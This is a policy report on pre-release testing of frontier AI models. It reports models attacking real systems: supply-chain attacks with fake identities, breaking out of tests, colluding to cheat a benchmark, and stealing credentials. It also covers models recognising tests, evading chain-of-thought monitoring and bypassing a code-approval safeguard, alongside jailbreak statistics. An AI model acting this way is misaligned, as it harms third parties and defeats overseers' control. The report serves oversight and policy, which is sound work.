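AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The result therefore indicates what the models could do if someone got past the safeguards, stole a model or misused it inside the company. To judge the danger from the public version, a minister also needs to know how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

The evidence on how well safeguards resist attack is mixed. In its December 2025 report, AISI said that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, had risen from minutes to several hours (Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). Two months later AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A minister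 can judge the effort an attack requires much better from the hours it takes than from a refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts, because real attackers change their prompts when they fail.

High success rates can also mislead. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of one kind of automated attack, which hides instructions in material the model reads, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. About 1 attack in 480 still works. If each attempt had the same chance, someone who tried 1,000 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI partly allows for this in a separate jailbreak test, where the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series.

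When testers find something alarming, their work protects the public only if somebody acts on it, and a response chosen in advance is harder to weaken under commercial pressure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example. Once the company concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy, it needed safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised action by the model, during development as well as before release. The company can also hold a model back. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour of this kind.

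A vague promise is much weaker. In September, OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought had become less useful for catching misbehaviour, and wrote that it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model was safe. It gave no number for the limit there. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI said was better at evading this monitoring in some tests. The decline may still have been within what OpenAI considered acceptable, but without a published limit, nobody outside the company could check.

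### AISI's simulation of an unauthorised attack

AISI's September evaluation of Astra focused on what the model would choose to do, which is harder to test than what it can do. Several AI models had recently attacked real, off-limits targets during cyber tests, so AISI used a simulation before Astra's release to test whether it would do the same.

AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a difficult cyber exercise, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and made it appear that someone had left the internet connected by accident. But other AI models simulated every response Astra received, so it could not reach a real system. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers switched off the classifiers, the automated filters OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

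Astra often tried to get in through software that other people maintained, which is called a supply-chain attack. It invented identities, made harmless contributions to win the maintainers' trust and then submitted malicious code. OpenAI's system card, published on the day of release, reports this behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI's instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500.

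AISI's own report, published 25 days after release, has a higher figure. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The 12% and the 29.2% come from separate sets of runs, so they should not be averaged. The gap between them, like the fall to 2 in 500, is a reason not to treat any one percentage as a fixed property of the model.

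In a subset of runs that AISI considered more likely to go wrong, the records of Astra's reasoning show that it always thought about what it was allowed to do and often went ahead anyway, which makes the result more troubling. It asked for permission in 81% of cases. In 27% it proceeded after receiving only automated messages, which it sometimes recognised as automated. But the model also frequently considered that the whole environment might be fake, and occasionally identified real errors in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the evaluation would be much weaker evidence about how it behaves outside the test.

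AISI had reason not to dismiss the result on that ground, since a model can be wrong about whether it is in a test. In earlier incidents, models from other developers had claimed that parts of their environment were simulated and then taken off-limits actions against real systems.

### What test recognition does to a clean result

With Astra, test recognition made a bad result harder to interpret. It is a bigger problem for good results, since a model that behaves well because it recognised a test may behave differently in ordinary use. This could happen without the model having a secret plan. Training rewards models for doing well on tasks that resemble tests, so a model could learn to be careful when a task looks like a test.

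A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would attack real systems. Suppose also that such a model would fail the test 90% of the time when it did not recognise it, and that a safe model would always pass. If the dangerous model can never recognise the test, a clean result should lower the tester's estimate from 10% to about 1%. If it recognises the test half the time and then behaves perfectly, a clean result should lower the estimate only to about 6%. If it always recognises the test, the estimate should stay at 10%.

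Repeating the same test, even a million times, would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it classifies the situation as a test.

Models already often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of this recognition. Apollo's figures cover only what a model writes down, and Astra is much better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. In one comparison of reasoning of similar length, it followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that never mentions a test may therefore have recognised it and left that out.

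One remedy is to make tests out of real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI models, and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 9.6% of cases, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than the 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI also showed another model pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. This method looks promising for everyday misbehaviour, but it is less useful for rare attacks on critical systems because a company has few real examples to copy.

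### How many clean trials the ceiling would need

Suppose the testers face none of those problems. They have the right version, an unlimited budget and a model that never recognises a test. They make a series of independent attempts to get past its safeguards, and every attempt fails. How low must the safeguards' true failure rate be?

If the safeguards fail with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

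(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The yearly ceiling worked out earlier for each of ten developers was a 1 in 50,000 chance of an event that kills 50 or more people. If 100 people a year make a serious attempt to use a developer's models for such an attack, and each one who gets past the safeguards succeeds, the safeguards can fail in at most 1/50,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 5 million attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need 3 × 5 million = 15 million trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, day and night, this would take more than 28 years.

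The number of attempts is a guess, and the assumption that every breach leads to mass deaths is harsh. Changing either has a large effect:

| Serious attempts a year | Breaches that lead to mass deaths | Tolerable failure rate per attempt | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | all | 1 in 5 million | 15 million |
| 1,000 | all | 1 in 50 million | 150 million |
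| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |

Existing tests are far smaller than most of these. AISI's 500 runs with stricter instructions produced two failures, so the true rate in that simulation could be a little over 1%. Even with no failures, the upper bound would have been 1 in 167. OpenAI's 54,218 simulated coding tasks produced no misbehaviour at its highest level of severity, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000, but only for tasks like those its own staff do. That bound is about 280 times higher than 1 in 5 million. OpenAI added a note to its system card six days after release, accepting that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

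Real attempts are not independent either. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, others can copy it, and the failure rate jumps. Fifteen million trials with known jailbreaks would not rule out a new one. The formula therefore gives the fewest trials that could be enough under ideal conditions. Tests alone cannot establish that a model is below the ceiling.

Showing that a model is dangerous takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe, so a government can reasonably act on a dozen bad results even if a thousand good ones would not reassure it. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

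### What a safety case adds

When engineers cannot test a rare disaster directly, they divide it into steps, gather evidence on each one and argue that the whole sequence is unlikely enough. A safety case sets out such an argument and its evidence for a stated use of a system. AISI has worked on safety cases for AI since 2024. It has published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities and an example safety case based on safeguards against misuse.

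A developer might argue that a biological attack has to get through three barriers. The attacker must defeat the model's safeguards, which the developer puts at 1 chance in 200. The company's monitoring must then fail to catch the attacker and close the account in time, at 1 in 50. Finally, the attacker must turn the model's help into a weapon that kills 50 people, at 1 in 500. Multiplying these gives 1 in 5 million. If testers could run clean trials of each barrier, they would need about 600, 150 and 1,500 trials, for a total of 2,250 instead of 15 million.

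Multiplying the three bounds relies on the barriers being independent. An attacker skilled enough to defeat the safeguards may also be better at avoiding detection and at laboratory work, which would make the true chance higher than the product. All three bounds are also less likely to hold than any one of them. If each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 14% chance that at least one is. Finally, the case covers only the routes to disaster that its writers thought of.

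The last barrier is particularly hard to measure, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. The closest substitute so far is a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference of about one person.

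The models may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut people's chances of success by about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. A trial would need around 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 5% to 10%. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its result can't support a safety case for the much stronger ones that people use now.

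About 6% of participants finished the sequence, far more than the 1 in 500 assumed in the imaginary safety case. The developer would have to show that other steps, such as obtaining materials and spreading the agent, would stop nearly all of the people who could finish it. The main advantage of writing the argument down is that a reviewer can find the weakest assumed number, which a list of test scores would hide, and ask for evidence.

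Safety cases also show when an old argument no longer works. The simplest argument is that a model cannot do the harm at all. After Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly argue this about Astra's cyber capabilities, so a case for releasing the model would have to depend on its safeguards. If a later model could also defeat the monitoring, the developer would need good evidence about how the model behaves when it believes nobody is watching, and test recognition undermines that evidence.

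Some safeguards work only under certain conditions, and a good case includes those conditions. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable biology models was effective, but might not remain so if users trained the models further. A developer could rely on this measure for a model it runs on its own computers, but not in the same way for one that anyone can download and retrain.

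A developer can still write a persuasive case for a conclusion it has already reached. Someone with no stake in the release needs to look for routes to disaster that the case omits, and to reject it if the evidence is weak. Even a sound case will rarely give an exact probability, but it can show a minister which assumptions would have to be wrong for the risk to exceed the ceiling.

### Testing before internal use

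The tests described so far could all be run the day before release, which can be too late. Developers use new models internally well before the public gets them, to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. During that time a thief could steal the model, or the model could act outside its instructions. Testing is also risky. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents in one of its own cyber evaluations taking sustained action against real people and organisations.

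Before staff can use a model of Astra's kind, OpenAI now requires it to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it stays within its instructions. Use is then restricted for a period before access widens. The company encrypts stored copies of the model and monitors all its work with tools, with people on call who can stop it. OpenAI introduced the first of these controls after its agents broke out of a test in July, and paused work that did not comply.

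The simulated coding tasks illustrate what such controls have to catch. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%, less than half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, it altered a safeguard that allowed only approved code into a live system, because a user had asked for an urgent change. In another, it extracted a secret access token and used it to read private messages. If a company gave such a model a million similar tasks a month, it could expect about 630 serious flags, possibly all before an outside tester had seen the model.

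An access agreement that covers only the period before public release leaves this stage to the developer. To close the gap, the agreement would have to give testers access before staff use a model widely, and again after any substantial change to its training or tools. The first round could be short and focus on whether the model tries to escape its limits, since the public cannot misuse a model it doesn't have yet. Testers would also have to keep the model off the open internet until they had some evidence that connecting it was safe.

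## Measuring whether companies keep to a voluntary system

Earlier access to models would protect the public only if developers kept granting it and acted on what the testers found. Under a voluntary system they can stop doing either. A minister who wants to know whether the system still works needs figures on what companies do, collected the same way each year, to spot a decline before an accident happens.

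### Six measures

Six figures would cover most of what a voluntary testing system promises:

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Participation | Developers with a working test agreement ÷ all developers whose frontier models are available in the country |
| Coverage | Frontier releases that outsiders tested beforehand ÷ all frontier releases |
| Access | Median days of access before release, and the share of tests that met a minimum standard |
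| Action | Serious findings that led the developer to fix, restrict or withhold the model ÷ all serious findings |
| Publication | Releases with a public account of the findings and the developer's response ÷ all frontier releases |
| Stability | Promises at least as strict at the end of the year as at the start ÷ all promises in force at the start |

The participation rate depends heavily on which developers the government counts. Suppose eight Western and four Chinese developers offer frontier models in Britain, and all of the Western developers but none of the Chinese ones take part. The rate is 100% for Western developers but 67% for all developers. The lower figure is more relevant to public safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that Chinese models that anyone can download are cheap and easy to adopt, and hard to control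 once released. A government could also weight developers by number of users, much as some laws use market share to assess industry schemes.

The coverage figure should count a release only if testers had the version that users got, or one very close to it. That figure would still miss models that staff use internally for months. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a second figure should count models in wide internal use.

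The minimum standard for access should include the conditions set out earlier, such as enough computing power and a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The number of days matters more as tests get longer. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours. A tester with three days, as Apollo had with the same model, could finish one such run but not two in a row.

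To compute the action rate, the testers need to define "serious" before they start and agree with the developer on what counts as a fix. A fix rarely blocks every attack, but it can make attacks much harder. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A workable rule would be to count a problem as fixed if the testers repeat their attack on the final version and find it harder by an agreed amount.

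### How sixteen companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of scoring in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using eight earlier commitments that companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.

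The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three indicators: whether a company attacked its own models to find flaws, whether it brought in outsiders to do so, and whether the work covered all the listed risks. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a point only if the company itself had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

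The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The gap is the size that a change in one company's score would produce, and they list Palantir as scoring zero in one place and full marks in another. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, the next weakest area, and 35% on red-teaming. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is high partly because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

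Some of the indicators relate directly to pre-deployment testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, which they did through their agreements with the US institute that became CAISI. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, and the company may have kept its promise in private. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of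 child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have done the same without making them. All the evidence is nearly two years old.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also made the White House commitments. The closest thing to a later scoring of companies on the Seoul commitments is Stelling and colleagues' grading of developers' safety policies, which covers what companies promise but not whether they keep their promises.

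In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates whole arrangements, including AISI and developers' voluntary commitments, on a scale from "failing" to "strong". He judges accountability by whether anyone can see what a company does, demand an explanation and impose consequences. Rost made the ratings alone and accepts that another analyst could reach different ones. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their scores, even with yes-or-no questions, so an official scorecard would need at least two scorers who publish their reasons.

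### AISI's record of access

Doubts about AISI's access to models began soon after its launch. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns in 2024 about Politico reports that AISI could not get some developers' models for testing before release. Developers had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park months earlier. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* explains that the committee was worried that AISI had no power to compel developers.

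By 2026 ministers sounded more confident. In February Narayan told Parliament that AISI's work before release, combined with enforcement of existing law afterwards, was "an appropriate starting position". His evidence was published in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In August he claimed to Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every Western frontier model, but without the numbers needed to check this.

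An exception emerged within weeks, when AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. He pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and wrote that it could still test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official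 confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

It is unclear who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Mint takes its absence as a sign that Anthropic was following the White House request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says Anthropic twice declined to submit a model within a month. The public loses the same protection either way, but the remedies differ. A British law could require an unwilling company to hand over a model, but it would be much less useful if American law forbade the company to do so. American law did forbid this in June, when an export-control order suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

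Washington had reversed its request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine said testing had resumed after the Trump administration had "blocked" access, a stronger word than most reports used. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

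Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI already lacked Mythos 5.1 earlier in September, so the real gap may have been longer. Narayan's announcement also does not settle the most important case, because he named a Google model, while the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, and he did not list everything AISI was testing. The Indian Express reported that, when asked about future access, he said a country that depends on foreign technology must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

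The percentage of releases tested is a poor measure of how much the untested ones matter. If AISI tested 11 of 12 releases in a year, coverage would be 92% whether the missing model was a minor update or the most capable hacking tool on the market. A government that reports coverage should therefore name the models its testers did not get and say who withheld them.

### The promise Anthropic rewrote

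Companies can also stay in the system while promising less. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

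Semafor headlined its report on the change *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument for such a change is that if a careful company stops alone, the public may be no safer, because less careful rivals will carry on. Transformer gave its article on the revision a harsher title, *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition weakens the pledge when the public would most need it, because companies have the strongest motive to cut corners when their rivals are close behind and none of them has a significant lead.

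The revision shows why counting promises can mislead. Anthropic built the new version around two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, so a simple tally might record one promise lost and two gained. The stability measure avoids this by tracking only the promises in force at the start of the year, but it still weights them equally. If a policy contained ten promises and a company weakened only the promise to pause, stability would be 90%. The record should therefore list any promise to stop, delay or withhold a model separately.

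Anthropic published its policy, so outsiders could compare the old and new versions, but they cannot do this with the confidential American testing framework or most access agreements. Companies also may not see their current cooperation as permanent. According to TechCentral, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request but cautioned that this level of government access should not become a permanent standard.

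### A scorecard for twelve releases

Suppose a minister receives this record for one year. Five developers, A to E, released twelve frontier models between them, and all except E agreed to testing. The testers count a serious finding as fixed only if they repeated the attack on the final version and confirmed the improvement. No developer restricted or withheld a model in response to a finding.

| Release | Developer | Days of access | Serious findings | Fixed before release | Results published |
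|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | A | 7 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | A | 5 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 4 | B | 14 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | B | 6 | 3 | 0 | no |
| 6 | B | 3 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 7 | C | 8 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 8 | C | 5 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 9 | C | 4 | 3 | 1 | no |
| 10 | D | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 11 | D | 2 | 0 | none to fix | yes |
| 12 | E | none | unknown | unknown | no |

Officials could truthfully tell the minister that 80% of developers take part and that testers saw 92% of models before release, with a median of five days' access. Results have been published for 50% of releases. Suppose the developers also kept nine of the ten promises they made at the start of the year, so stability is 90%. But they fixed only 5 of the 20 serious findings, or 25%. The five percentages average 67%, and a minister could easily conclude from that figure that the system mostly works.

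The verdict should depend on the 25% figure, because testing makes the public safer mainly when a developer changes, restricts or withholds a model as a result. Here, developers released eight of the twelve models with at least one serious problem they already knew about. If developer E joined and treated its findings as the others do, participation and coverage would both rise to 100%, but most of the problems that testers found would still reach the public.

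The action rate means little unless coverage and access are adequate. If testers had seen only release 4, the rate would be 100%. A developer can also improve its rate by giving testers less time. Testers found nothing in release 11 after two days of access, which could mean that the model was safe or that they had barely started. If they had also had too little time to find anything in releases 3, 5, 6 and 8, total findings would fall from 20 to 11 and the action rate would rise from 25% to 45%, although no model would be safer. The minister should count only tests that met the minimum standard of access and treat the other releases as untested.

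Outsiders would see a higher share of findings fixed than the minister would. Developers fixed four of the eight findings in the six published reports, or 50%, but only one of the twelve findings in the five unpublished tests. The overall rate is 25%, half the rate in the published reports.

Two adjustments would make the rate fairer. First, the record should list every unfixed finding of the most serious kind separately, because a workable recipe for a pathogen matters more than several ways of getting hacking advice. Second, when a developer rejects a finding, someone else should decide whether to remove it from the total. The developer will sometimes have good grounds, for instance if the attack depends on conditions no user could create.

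### What outsiders cannot calculate

Nobody could fill in that table for real models from public information. Outsiders can estimate participation roughly, because governments and companies have announced some of their agreements. They can also measure the stability of published policies, though not of confidential agreements. The other measures are harder for outsiders to estimate.

On coverage, the government has given the number of models tested but not the number released. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI had tested over 30 models, the same figure he had given in October 2025. Either AISI tested few new models in those six months or nobody updated the figure. The figure also mixes different kinds of test. The December 2025 trends report covered over 30 models, including some open-source ones, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI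 Trends Report* (2025). The open-source models may already have been public when AISI examined them.

Information about testers' access is scattered. Apollo's three days with Astra are on record, but no one regularly publishes figures that would show whether testers are getting more time or less.

The action rate is the most important measure, but it has the least useful public evidence. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers addressed before release. He did not say how many they left unaddressed. If developers had fixed 40, his statement would be true whether AISI had found 42 or 160, but the action rate would be 95% in the first case and 25% in the second.

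The missing total would help to test developers' assurance to MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them (Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). A low action rate would show how often a company had called a model safe when the public testers still had a serious objection.

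Anyone can count the reports AISI has released on named models and compare them with a list of frontier releases. But without knowing how many tests AISI ran, nobody can tell whether it publishes most of its results or a favourable selection. The trends report does not solve this, because it combines the results of many models to show general progress.

AISI could supply most of the missing figures. It knows which models it received and when, what it found, and which attacks still worked when retested. It could publish yearly totals without describing any vulnerability. If totals for so few developers would reveal too much about one of them, a parliamentary committee could see the details in private.

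This would require closer cooperation with Parliament than MPs got in 2026. On 7 September the chair of what was then the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI would also be reporting on companies whose goodwill it needs for access, which gives it a reason to present their record favourably. Someone who does not depend on those companies should check how AISI classifies findings as serious or fixed.

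## Reading incidents as evidence about the testing system

Incidents can reveal failures that nobody planned to measure, whereas yearly figures on access and fixes depend on what testers and developers decide to record. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line) had acted against real organisations without permission. Supporters and critics of voluntary testing can both cite these cases, so officials need a consistent way to interpret them.

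### Four questions for any incident

1. What happened, and what harm did it do? The answer should cover the dates, the models, the safeguards in use and the damage, and note who supplied each fact.
2. Which part failed? The developer may have failed to contain the model, testers may not have looked for the behaviour, staff may have ignored a warning, or the company may have told people too late.
3. Was the voluntary system meant to catch it? An agreement to test models before release promises nothing about a model that the developer never plans to release.
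4. Would a legal duty have changed the outcome? This requires naming a specific duty and the date on which it would have made a difference.

If the system was meant to catch the problem and missed it, the incident is evidence of poor performance. If the system was never meant to catch it but a law could have, the incident shows a gap in the system's coverage. If neither would have helped, we can learn something from the incident about the dangers of AI, but little about how to regulate testing.

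The first findings about an incident will often be provisional. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether its training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

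### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. From 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, largely to find ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

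Containment had failed two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the problems were. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

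OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company believes the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's update to the first disclosure (2026), so voluntary testing before release was not meant to catch it. Testing the public version of a similar model might also have missed the danger. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls.

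A duty to monitor powerful models during internal tests might have stopped the attack. A duty to report unauthorised internet access might also have stopped it. Such a duty could have given OpenAI and a regulator about six weeks' warning if the staff who noticed the access in May had recognised it as reportable.

### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published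 malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. Bringing in an outside evaluator therefore did not make the test safe, and may have added to the confusion over who was responsible for containment.

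Monitoring failed as well. Only 1 run in about 23,500 involved a breach, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. To find problems this rare, a company has to scan every run automatically, preferably while the test is running.

Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, also attributes them to badly configured tests. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, while a newer research model stopped after realising the same. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

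### The Medicare portal and the 83-day delay

The Australian incident did little damage, but it is the best publicly documented case of late disclosure. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal evaluation broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" (KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026).

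Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to set out the delay day by day. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, at least 29 days later. The government made the breach public 14 days after that, on 24 September.

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since OpenAI found the case in a review of billions of runs. But the portal's owner could have started its own checks after a brief warning, and until then anyone else who found the weakness could have exploited it.

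The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, so they still depended on the company for the basic facts.

A rule requiring developers to report within, say, 72 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward to mid-August at the latest. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because that would have required better monitoring. The rule would also have needed to name an official required to receive the report and act on it.

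### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI had a similar failure in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks, with the developers' cyber filters switched off and internet access deliberately left on. AISI reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

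In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented agents from succeeding.

This happened in 21% of Mythos 5's runs, but that rate is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one connected series, and some agents used accounts and instructions left by earlier agents. In some runs, faulty prompts also led the agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the task within its intended limits.

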